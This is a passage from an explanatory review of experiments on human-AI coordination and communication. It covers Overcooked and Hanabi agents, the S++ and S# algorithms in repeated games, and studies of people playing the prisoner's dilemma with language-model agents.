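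Woodward and colleagues' assistant provides the strongest evidence of an agent discovering cues for itself. Without being told that either was useful, it learned to follow a partner and to ask a question by moving. But it learned this from another network, in a world with five possible actions, and the test with people did not establish which of their movements it relied on. Walking towards a lemon is evidence about a goal even when nobody else is present, whereas a glance at a partner or a pause to let them go first is a more social cue. None of these experiments shows an agent discovering from repeated work with one person that such a cue matters. A good test would be to hide or delay one cue at a time and see whether coordination gets worse.

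Even if an agent noticed the right cues, they would still be ambiguous. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People also react late or in anticipation, so the agent may attribute the reaction to the wrong event.

Differences between people make this harder. Suppose one person pauses 60% of the time when unsure and 10% when sure, while a slower person pauses 60% of the time when unsure and 50% when sure. If both are equally likely to be sure or unsure, a pause means an 86% chance that the first is unsure but only a 55% chance that the second is. An agent that averaged their habits would estimate 67% for both, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. It could do better by learning each person's habits separately, but it would need to find out afterwards whether the person had been unsure. Cui and colleagues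 trained one network for everyone, but expect that training for a particular user would help.

Partners who adapt can also make an agent's guesses correct. Two of the participants who built towers with Parekh and Losey's robot copied its previous choice. LILI nearly always took the middle block, so they ended up taking it too, and LILI's matching rates were highest with these two. Each coordinated with the robot, but it had learned nothing about which block they would have chosen without it. To find that out, it would sometimes have to choose a different block and see whether the person followed.

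## Can practice with simulated partners replace practice with the person?

An agent that tries different choices to see how a person reacts takes that person's time, and people tire long before a typical learning agent has enough data. Parekh and Losey's robot therefore practised with simulated partners first. Most coordination agents go further and do all their learning before they interact with a person.

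Their usual testing ground is Overcooked, a video game about cooks sharing a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two players walk around a grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put it on a plate and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. No action sends a message, so a player can only tell from the partner's behaviour whether the partner is about to fetch a plate.

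There are five standard kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the players share a loop and block each other if they walk in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it, but only if one player puts them down and the other picks them up.

### Why practice with a copy goes wrong

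By 2019, self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues argue that in such games an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In their example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a game with a shared reward, an agent may aim for 8 points that depend on its partner making the best move. If the partner does something else, the agent may get 1 point, the worst possible result.

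In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually played as if everyone would walk in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Either rule works when an agent plays with a copy of itself, but people had no such preference, and an agent would keep colliding with its human partner until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one, and would stand waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

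More self-play does not solve this problem. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in a competitive game, each copy keeps looking for weaknesses in the other, so both keep meeting new situations. In a cooperative game, once two copies have settled on going clockwise, neither gains by trying the other direction, and a new partner has no way of knowing which convention they chose.

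The remedies differ in what they vary during practice. Let S(p, q, k) be the average score when agent q works with partner p in kitchen k.

| Method | What the agent q learns to maximise |
|---|---|
| Self-play | S(q, q, k) in one kitchen |
| Human model | S(h, q, k), where h imitates people |
| Varied population | The average of S(p, q, k) over a pool of partners p |
| Generative model | The average of S(p, q, k) over newly generated partners p |
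| Many kitchens | The average of S(q, q, k) over kitchens k |

### Better practice partners

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to predict what a person would do next, a method called behavioural cloning. Their agent began with self-play and gradually shifted to practising with this human model. They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent for all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than agents trained through self-play or together in a population. It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The significance test appears to treat each person's results in different kitchens as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than it looks.

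The human model was crude. It sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so the researchers had to add a rule that made it move at random when this happened. In two kitchens it played much worse than people do. It also never adapted to its partner, whereas the real participants worked out the agents' habits and kept out of their way. An agent that practises with such a model cannot learn that a person will adapt to it.

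Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied population of agents. In the first stage of their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), 32 agents each learn by self-play from different random starting weights, so they can arrive at different conventions. The designers save a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end, which gives 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert. In the second stage, a new agent practises with all of these partners. Their weights stay fixed, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

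FCP agents did much better when their practice partners included partly trained agents. Paired with a model of human play, they delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when they had practised only with fully trained agents. Paired with an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. One reason may be that people spend much of the game standing still. Fully trained agents rarely do, so an agent that has practised only with them has little experience of working around someone who isn't moving.

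In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. FCP had the highest average score, ahead of agents trained through self-play, in a population trained together, or with a human model. But the human model was built from only five recorded games per kitchen, with half the data set aside for testing. The result shows that training with a good population can beat training with a human model built from little data, but it doesn't show that human data is unnecessary.

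The order reversed in a harder kitchen. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, added a layout in which players choose between onion and tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. There, practice with a human model beat practice with any of three simulated populations. Their own method, GAMMA, can use both kinds of data:

1. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, which stands for a player's style or skill.
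2. A second network predicts that player's next action from z and what the player has seen and done so far.
3. For each practice game, the designers draw a new z at random. The second network then plays as a partner with that style, which may be a mixture of styles in the recordings.
4. If they have a few games by real people, they also fine-tune the networks on them and draw z from around the average of those games, so that the partners play more like people.

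Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in 60-second games in the new kitchen and Counter Circuit. GAMMA with a little human data scored 60% more than the best rival in Counter Circuit and 43% more in the new kitchen. Part of the gain came from the generated partners alone. In the new kitchen, an agent that practised with partners generated from a simulated population scored 88, compared with 64 for one that practised directly with that population.

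Generated partners can still lack skills that were missing from the population they were modelled on. One population never learned to use tomatoes, so the partners modelled on it didn't either, and the agent trained with them did badly with people who used tomatoes.

### Changing the agent or the kitchen

Practising with varied partners helps only if the agent can respond to them differently. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) therefore splits the agent into three parts. A manager with a memory tracks the game and selects one of five or six skills, depending on the kitchen. A controller turns the skill into moves, and a third part determines when to switch skills. The agent practises with 16 self-play partners that vary in style and ability.

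In earlier agents of this kind, the skills tended to become copies of each other. Intrinsic Action Disentanglement (IAD), the method that Ahmad and colleagues propose, pays the controller a bonus for keeping them apart. In situation s, with skill z, the bonus is

Σ π(a | s, z) log [π(a | s, z) / π(a | s)]

where the sum runs over the actions a. Here π(a | s, z) is the probability of an action under the chosen skill, and π(a | s) is its average over all skills, weighted by how likely the manager is to pick each. Suppose there are two equally likely skills, one of which walks clockwise 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average is 50%, and the bonus is about 0.53 bits. If both walk clockwise 90% of the time, the bonus is zero.

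This formula does not refer to the partner. Two skills could differ in ways that help nobody, and only the ordinary reward for soup encourages useful ones. During training, the designers reduce the weight on the bonus from 1 to 0.05.

Thirty people were recruited online to play one session of about 20 minutes with IAD and another with HiPT, an earlier agent with skills, in random order. Twenty-four completed both sessions.

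| Kitchen | Mean reward with HiPT | Mean reward with IAD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 46% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 58% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

Ahmad and colleagues report gains of 22% to 47%, but their own means give gains of 30% to 75%, as shown in the last column. IAD is ahead in every kitchen by either calculation, but they report no spread and no significance test for the results with people. Participants also never played with an FCP agent, a stronger rival that outscored HiPT in all five kitchens when the partner was a model of human play. IAD beat FCP in those simulated tests, so it may well do so with people too.

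Another option is to keep training the agent with a copy of itself but vary the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to handle arbitrary layouts. Jha and colleagues tested this with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. A rule like "walk clockwise" fails in a kitchen without a loop, so the agent has to learn habits that work across more layouts. Its training took 3 billion steps, which would be 19 years of non-stop play at five steps a second, the pace of Strouse and colleagues' games with people.

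Eighty people then played with this agent and several others, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The agent had never seen either kitchen, but it scored significantly more than an FCP agent that had trained in them. It scored less than E3T, which had also trained in the test kitchens. E3T is a self-play method that makes the practice partner act partly at random and learns to predict the partner's moves. In simulated tests on 100 new kitchens, both FCP and E3T scored nothing.

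People also collided least often with the agent trained in many kitchens. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general norm of getting out of the way. The collision counts fit that explanation, but an agent can also avoid collisions by doing less. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) similarly uses 6,000 generated kitchens, but it tested its agent in five unseen kitchens with a model of human play, so it adds little evidence about coordination with real strangers.

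### Hanabi and its stand-in people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other hints about colour or number, and a team can score up to 25. The hints are overt messages, so Hanabi does not test coordination without overt communication. But players also attach unstated meanings to hints. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a meaning no human partner would immediately guess.

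*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sets up a standard test of how well agents cope with human conventions. The researchers trained simulated human partners on over 100,000 two-player games from an online Hanabi site, and released only 1,858 of those games to developers. Each agent below played 1,000 two-player games with the simulated partners.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score |
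|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Practice with a human model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| FCP | None | 14.01 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |

Off-belief learning trains a series of players, each reasoning one step further than the last, which discourages arbitrary codes. It came out ahead without any human data. But practice with a human model reached 22.59 when the model learned from the full set of games. That score makes the method look better than it is, since the stand-ins learned from the same games, but it suggests that the shortage of data was a large part of the problem. FCP's low score also suggests that a population covering the styles of play in a small kitchen may miss most of those in a game with hidden cards.

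No people played in this challenge, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that the simulated partners still need to be checked against real players. These partners also learned from players who share a published set of conventions, so a beginner who doesn't know those conventions would play differently.

An earlier Hanabi agent did face real people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used a rule that weighs what a person would do against what would score best:

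P(a) ∝ π(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here π(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) is the agent's expected score from that action, and a larger λ keeps the agent closer to human habits. Suppose people choose one hint 80% of the time and another 20%, and the second is worth half a point more. The agent chooses the more common hint 71% of the time when λ is 1, but only 25% of the time when λ is 0.2. By varying λ, Hu and colleagues created practice partners of different strengths that all played in a recognisably human way.

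The finished agent did better than human experts when each joined unfamiliar players of mixed ability without a warm-up game. In a second experiment, experts did better over repeated games with this agent than with one that had practised against an ordinary human model.

### Adapting during a game and learning over many

An agent that has stopped learning can still respond to its partner during a game. Yang and Mavrogiannis's network-based carrying robot did this, and so does IAD's manager. In demonstration sessions, whichever way the person walked around the ring, the agent went the same way. One of Liang and colleagues' participants noticed an agent putting onions on the counter as they did, and wrote that "it learned about my behavior". The agent's training was already over, so it must have been reacting in a way it had learned earlier.

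Learning that accumulates from one game to the next is different, and the studies gave people and agents little opportunity for it.

| Study | Participants | Contact with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | One type of agent across five kitchens |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | A share of 20 one-minute games |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | 60-second games, with agents in random order |
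| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Rounds of 200 steps, with agents in random order |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 24 | One session of about 20 minutes |
| Hu and colleagues, second experiment | Experts | Repeated games |

None of the Overcooked studies measured whether an agent got better with the same person from one meeting to the next. Liang and colleagues and Jha and colleagues used an agent from a different training run in each game, so a person had little chance to get used to its habits. Hu and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to measuring this, but their method carries nothing over from earlier games, so any improvement in those pairs would have come from the experts' learning.

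Two other Hanabi studies allowed a little repetition. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played four games with one agent and then four with another. In one study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games with each of three partners, one of them human. The 2026 paper describes this as a limited form of interaction over time. Parekh and Losey's robot, which predicted how a person's choices would change between rounds, is the better example of an agent using its past interactions, though its task was much simpler.

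Practice in simulation can therefore replace a good deal of an agent's early training, but these experiments don't show how much an agent would gain from learning about a particular person over time. If a person always walks clockwise and a fixed agent needs ten seconds to notice, it will spend a sixth of every one-minute game relearning this, however often the two have played. To measure the benefit of remembering a partner, an experimenter could let pairs play for several days, then reset the agent's memory in half of them. If scores fell only in those pairs, the agent's knowledge of the person had been helping, but if they did not fall, the person had probably been doing most of the adapting.

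### Did people prefer the agents they scored best with?

People often preferred the partners they scored higher with, but not always. A pair can score well even with a poor agent, because the person can make up for it by doing more of the work. Strouse and colleagues asked participants which of their last two partners they preferred, and FCP ranked first in both preference and score. But participants also preferred the agent trained with a human model to the one from a population of agents trained together, although they delivered about the same number of soups with each. Ratings of GAMMA also mostly followed its scores.

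Jha and colleagues found that E3T scored highest, but people gave better ratings to the agents trained in many kitchens, which they considered less frustrating and more adaptive. The difference in ratings from E3T was significant for a version with some extra training in the test kitchen. Jha and colleagues suspect that their agent lost points by going along with people's poor strategies, in which case its score was lower partly because of the adaptiveness that people liked.

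In Hanabi, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) noted that people considered agents with hand-written rules better teammates than learned agents, although the learned agents scored slightly higher. That had changed by 2025, when agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings from the 241 participants in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. But the agents that did best with unfamiliar artificial partners were not always the ones people rated highest, so developers cannot rely on simulated scores to choose an agent people will want to work with. Ahmad and colleagues report only the rewards from IAD's games with people, not whether the participants liked playing with it.

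## How much does an explicit channel add?

None of the Overcooked players could send messages, so their scores don't show how much messages would have helped. Other researchers have measured this by having people play the same game with and without a way to talk. Messages made a large difference in mixed-motive games. Results vary in common-interest tasks, and in one kitchen the teams with a two-way channel did worst.

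Messages in a mixed-motive game are usually cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs or bind anyone, so it isn't obvious why they should help. In repeated Chicken, one driver can promise to swerve next time if the other swerves now, and then go straight again. The promise is worth something only because the game continues and the other driver can refuse to swerve again if it is broken.

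### Holding out for a better deal

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, wanted an algorithm that could cooperate with people in many such games. They first compared 25 existing algorithms in repeated two-player, two-action games lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. Some simple rules, such as a version of tit-for-tat (which copies the partner's last move), did well in one kind of game but not across the full range. Only one algorithm, S++, did well on all six measures at every length.

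S++ does not learn individual moves. It learns which of several ready-made strategies to follow:

1. It uses the payoffs to find five compromises, ranging from an equal split to deals that favour one player.
2. It builds two strategies around each compromise. One simply plays its part in the deal. The other also punishes a partner who breaks the deal, until the partner has lost more than they gained.
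3. It adds three more strategies, including one that guards against the worst case and one that responds to the partner's past behaviour.
4. It estimates the potential of each strategy, meaning the highest average payoff it could bring, and drops those whose potential is below its aspiration level, α.
5. It follows one of the remaining strategies for m rounds, moves α towards the average payoff R from those rounds, and goes back to step 4.

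The formula for the last step is

α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the aspiration level changes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. S++ could aim for mutual cooperation, which earns it 3 a round, or for a lopsided deal in which it defects every other round while its partner always cooperates. The lopsided deal earns S++ an average of 4 a round and its partner 1.5.

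Suppose α starts at 4, λ is 0.9, and S++ reconsiders after every round. At first, only the lopsided deal is acceptable. If the partner responds by defecting and S++ earns 1 a round, α falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. Mutual cooperation becomes acceptable in the fifth round, but by then the partner has seen four rounds of attempted bullying.

Two copies of S++ usually get past this phase and cooperate, but people paired with S++ often did not. In a first study, people played four games of at least 50 rounds with S++, with a simpler learning algorithm, or with each other. People and S++ cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either, so the algorithm was not the only problem.

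Crandall and colleagues define cooperation as the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1, so the product is (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4 for mutual cooperation but only (4 − 1)(1.5 − 1) = 1.5 for the lopsided deal.

### Adding cheap talk

S# is S++ with cheap talk. At the start of each round, both players can choose messages from a fixed list, and neither sees the other's messages before sending their own. S# bases its messages on the strategy it is following, so it normally does what it has announced. If that strategy includes punishment, S# proposes a deal and threatens to punish any breach. Later it may praise a partner who keeps to the deal, or say that it forgives one it has punished.

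S# also uses its partner's proposals. When a partner proposes a deal, S# considers only the strategies that fit the deal, if at least one of them meets S#'s aspiration level. In the example above, a proposal to cooperate would make no difference in the first four rounds. From the fifth, S# could move to mutual cooperation without trying its other options first. It uses proposals less often when they come from partners who break them, and it stops sending messages to partners who repeatedly ignore its own proposals.

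In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a third game with each other and with S#. Players could not tell from the screen whether their partner was a person. Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. They also helped pairs start cooperating sooner.

Two copies of S++ playing without messages cooperated about as often as people who could talk. Messages are therefore not essential when both players follow the same strategy, as they do in self-play but not when one player is human.

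Pairs of people did worse than pairs of S# even when they could talk. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation had begun to work, which nearly always lost them points, and many broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that without these two habits, pairs of people could have done nearly as well as pairs of S#, assuming the people's behavior otherwise stayed the same.

### Why silent pairs settled for less

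In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) examined what goes wrong without communication. They used a game called the Block Dilemma. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks, which differ in colour, shape and value, until each has three. A player earns the total value of their blocks in cents if the blocks all share a colour, all share a shape, or have nothing in common. A player with any other set loses a quarter of that value.

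The squares are the best set. Both players do well over time if one takes the squares and the other the triangles, and they swap in the next round. A safer solution gives each player a decent set in every round, but both earn less than they would by swapping. Each pair played 15 rounds, and the experimenters did not tell people how many there would be.

| Pair | Who could send messages? | Number of pairs | Result |
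|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Both | 10 | Many took turns with the squares |
| Two people | Neither | 10 | None took turns, and most rounds ended in the safe solution |
| Two copies of S# | Neither | 40 | Many learned to take turns, though one copy sometimes bullied the other |
| Person and robot | Only the person | 12 | They cooperated in about 25% of rounds, and three pairs took turns for at least two rounds |
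| Person and robot | Both, including the robot's proposals | 22 | They cooperated more than twice as often |
| Person and disguised S# | Neither | 10 | They fought more than two people did |

People who could talk earned $1.08 a round each, compared with $0.67 for those who couldn't. The talking pairs could also use gestures and expressions, while the silent pairs sat behind blinders that hid their faces. The extra 41 cents is therefore the value of talk and visible reactions together. Silent partners who could see each other might have done better.

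Whiting and colleagues could see from the conversations how talking had helped the pairs. The last column of this table lists what a silent player would have to do instead.

| What talk supplied | Example or use | Without talk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | One player wanted to alternate between red and blue sets until the other suggested squares and triangles | Each player must find the better plan alone |
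| Negotiation | The players agree who gets the squares first | Both may go for the squares, and both may lose money |
| Confirmation | Each player learns that the other intends to swap | A player must give up the squares once and see whether the partner returns the favour |
| Threats | A player wondered aloud about retaliating, then did so, and got the squares in the next round | The partner must work out what a punishment is for |

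Talk did not always lead to the best plan. In one pair, a player claimed before the first round that alternating between red and blue sets was ideal. The partner agreed without checking the sums, and they alternated throughout.

Confirming a shared rule is especially hard without an explicit channel. A player who takes the triangles and leaves the squares may be offering to take turns, being generous, or giving in. As in the coordination games that Goyal and Janssen studied, a single round is consistent with several rules for how to play the next one. If the player was offering to take turns and the partner keeps taking the squares, the player has lost money for nothing.

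The safe solution at first pays less than S#'s aspiration level, so each copy of S# takes this risk and tries either to take turns or to keep the squares for itself. People who can't talk usually choose the safe solution. Either the risky or the safe approach can work when both players use it, but a silent robot and a person often took blocks that the other needed, and both lost money.

The robot experiment alone does not establish that strategy was the problem. Participants knew they were playing with a robot, which might have made them less cooperative. They could also still speak to it, using a list of phrases, and their proposals affected its choices. In the last study, the other player was a person who secretly followed S#'s instructions, and neither player could speak. Participants fought this partner more than silent pairs of people fought each other (p = 0.014) and earned about half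 as much as people in those pairs. The drop in cooperation was not quite significant (p = 0.087), which is unsurprising with ten participants. The mismatch in strategy seems to have mattered more than attitudes to robots.

Messages from the robot helped turn people's proposals into action. Of the 28 people who discussed taking turns with a robot that sent some signal, 23 did so, compared with three of the eight whose robot sent none.

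Some of the robot's signals contained no proposals. In one condition, its face showed emotions such as joy and anger, its eyes followed the person, and it talked about its feelings. People cooperated with it significantly more than with the robot that sent no signals (p = 0.007). The emotions matched the state of the algorithm, so people may have used them to predict how the robot would respond. They may also just have liked the expressive robot more.

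The robot's proposals raised both players' earnings, from $0.46 to $0.76 a round for the person and from $0.76 to $1.04 for the robot. But the proposals were often unfair. The robot proposed always keeping the squares for itself in 12 of the 22 games where it could make proposals, while people asked for this in only four.

### One chat with a language model

S# and the robot could use only set phrases. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people chat freely with GPT-5.2, a large language model, and then play a prisoner's dilemma with it. Of the 234 participants, 54 played with each other, and the rest knew that they were playing with an AI.

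Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Everyone played seven games. The experimenters reset the AI before each game, so it started with no memory of the person it was playing with.

| Partner | When they could chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated | Both cooperated, games 1–3 | Both cooperated, games 5–7 |
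|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Never | 54 | 49% | 34% | 52% |
| AI | Once before each game | 72 | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | About 77% | 65% | 70% |

A single chat raised people's cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added almost nothing more. Without a chat, the AI already cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while people did so in only 50–65%, so the chat changed people's opening moves rather than the AI's.

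A person does not need much confidence in the AI to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the AI either always defects, or cooperates until the person defects and then defects for the rest of the game. If the AI is cooperative, a person who cooperates gets an average total of 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points. A person who defects gets 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one, for an average total of 105. If the AI always defects, a person who cooperates once and then defects averages 68 points, and one who defects from the start averages 85. Cooperating first therefore gains 45 points if the AI is cooperative and loses 17 if it is not, so it is the better choice if the person thinks there is at least a 17/62, or 27%, chance that the AI is cooperative.

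Without chat, a person has to risk those 17 points to find out, whereas in a chat the AI can state its plan first. The AI isn't bound by its statement, but both players gain if it is true, so the person has some reason to believe it.

Cooperation broke down in 64% of the silent games, and in nearly every case the person defected first. The AI almost always punished this, often until the game ended. With one chat beforehand, cooperation broke down in 27% of games.

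People needed very few words to coordinate with each other. Their chats had a median length of two words, and only 3% of their statements contained a rule for how to respond to the other player. People told the AI more about their reasoning, perhaps because it sent long, strategic messages.

Promises were also more reliable than threats. In the chats with the AI, players kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if their partner did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine the people and the AI.

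The silent group and the pairs of people played in Birmingham, while the groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter because both laboratories recruit similar students. A difference between the two student groups is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. Such a difference could more easily explain why people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with each other, a gap that was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the last three games.

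Anwar and Georgalos had no group of human pairs who played without a chat, so their experiment can't show whether a chat helps more with a person or with an AI. They followed the design of an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which a chat before each game raised cooperation between people by 53 points. But the players in that earlier experiment sometimes received wrong information about each other's moves.

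### Fair, selfish and obliging agents

People do not always cooperate with a machine that promises to cooperate. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 students in China play the prisoner's dilemma with each other or with agents based on GPT-4. They gave each agent one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued only their own payoff, cooperative agents tried to help their partner, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with slightly more weight on their own.

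Each student played ten rounds with a new partner every time, so this was not a repeated game between the same two players. Every pair exchanged two messages each before choosing. The study compares different partners but has no silent group, so it can't establish what the messages added.

The half of the students who knew whether their partners were people or machines cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, and significantly less often with selfish or cooperative agents. Selfish agents often broke their promises, so it makes sense that students defected against them. Cooperative agents always kept theirs, but students broke agreements with them more often than with fair agents.

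Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents succeeded because they behaved more like people, who are willing to cooperate but may stop if others don't. Across the three personas, people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. This doesn't show that designers should make agents break promises, because it is only a correlation and the personas differed in other ways.

People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in more than four-fifths of rounds when they could chat, even though it seldom defected first. This may be because GPT-5.2 met the same person again in the next round and could retaliate, whereas people who defected against one of Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents never faced that agent again.

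### Messages between partners with a shared goal

When partners share a goal, how much a message adds depends largely on what each partner can't see. They have no reason to lie, which could make messages more useful to them than to partners with different goals, but they also have less to negotiate and can often see what they need to know.

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Both players could see the whole kitchen and everything the other did. The designers made it hard to tell which burger a player was making. All three burgers contained bread, two contained beef and two contained lettuce, so no single ingredient identified the burger.

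The teams could send messages in both directions, in one direction, or not at all. People clicked buttons to send messages, such as a request for an ingredient, and the agent wrote short sentences. Teams scored lower with two-way messages than in the other conditions. Most participants thought messages added to their workload, and they tended to overlook them. In this kitchen, one partner could usually learn which burger the other was making by watching a few more moves. A message saved that wait, but one partner had to stop to send it and the other had to read it.

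The same experiment tested whether the agent could adapt to a person by watching them. Every 75 time steps, the language model reviewed the game so far and wrote a note about the person's habits, such as a preference for urgent orders. The agent used these notes to choose its actions. Each participant played with and without this feature. It had no significant effect on the score, but people felt that they understood the agent better and that it understood them better. They based this judgement more on its behaviour than on its messages. A game lasted 500 time steps, so the model could write only six notes.

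Gnomes at Night is a better test of what messages can add, because each player has walls that the other can't see and only one knows where the treasure is. Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) recruited 150 people online for *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*. Each played five rounds with another person, with an agent that could exchange typed messages, or with a mute agent.

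The talking agent used a language model to sort each message into one of nine types, such as a direction, a refusal or a question. It then planned its next move by simulating many ways the game could continue. If the person refused a move, the agent assumed that a wall blocked it and stopped planning to go that way. If two moves looked equally good, it chose the one the person had asked for.

Pairs with the talking agent took fewer turns than pairs with the mute one in four of the five rounds. The overall difference was significant (p < 0.05), although the test seems to treat rounds played by the same person as independent. Messages did not help in the fifth round, where a long wall blocked the way to the treasure. The players had to plan many moves ahead, but the agent could only ask for the next move. Pairs of people did much better in that round than pairs with either agent. People playing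 together each sent about seven messages per round, whereas the talking agent sent nearly 18 and its human partner sent nine.

The mute agent was a weak comparison because its planner could learn about the person's walls only from messages. A silent agent can do better by interpreting its partner's detours. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a helper to do this in a similar game, and it closed more than nine-tenths of the gap in success between guessing and receiving messages, although its partners were programs rather than people.

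Besides a shared language, an explicit channel can use a code that machines have developed through self-play. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can learn such a code in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*. Their agents had a limited set of tokens to describe what they could see and, unlike in Pavlovian signalling, learned which one to send. The agents' representations of the tokens captured how their meanings were related, and people learned this code faster and better than one whose tokens had no such relation.

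In a second experiment, people worked with several agents to get through a junction where the drivers could not see each other. Teams did best, and people had a lower mental load, when the agents sent messages at only some time steps. Many messages were probably unnecessary, because when the agents worked without people at a medium-difficulty junction, sending messages about a quarter of the time instead of all the time reduced their success rate only from 95.9% to 93.1%. But Karten and colleagues chose tasks in which a team needs messages to do its best, and they compared different codes and message frequencies, so their main results provide little evidence of how well a silent team could do.

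### Would longer practice close the gap?

The silent pairs in these studies had little time to learn about each other. People played 15 rounds with the robot, five rounds with the mute gnome, and about five at a time with GPT-5.2. The robot could learn during its 15 rounds, but GPT-5.2 started afresh with every game. None of the studies ran long enough to show a convention that takes a hundred rounds to develop.

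The best sign that practice helps comes from the silent games with GPT-5.2. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. With one chat before each game, it rose only from 79% to 83%. The advantage of chatting therefore fell by about a third, from 45 points to about 30, although Anwar and Georgalos, who report these figures, write that the effect of the chat does not fade with experience. The later games were shorter, which may account for some of this, since a short game leaves less time for cooperation to break down. Also, only the people were learning from game to game. An AI that remembered them might have won their trust sooner, for example by forgiving someone who had usually cooperated before.

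Practice may not help a pair that has settled on a poor convention. In the Block Dilemma, silent human pairs cooperated more as the game went on, but they did so by choosing the safe solution. Once that solution works, neither player has an obvious reason to try another. Talking led many pairs to a solution that no silent pair reached, so here it did more than speed up learning.

A longer relationship would give a silent player more reason to take a risk. Suppose the safe solution pays about 67 cents a round, taking turns pays about 108, and a player who offers the partner the squares loses the full 67 cents if the partner does not reciprocate. With ten rounds left, a successful offer gains 410 cents, so it is worth making if the chance of success is at least 67/(410 + 67), or 14%. With a hundred rounds left, a chance of 1.6% is enough.

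A robot could use the same reasoning by starting with the safe solution that people prefer, then occasionally leaving the squares for its partner to see whether they return the favour. Whiting and colleagues recommend that machines either match people's caution or make the better solution look more attainable, and this robot would do both. S++, by contrast, considers the safe solution only after its more ambitious plans have failed.

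## How should an agent decide when to communicate in a well-defined task?

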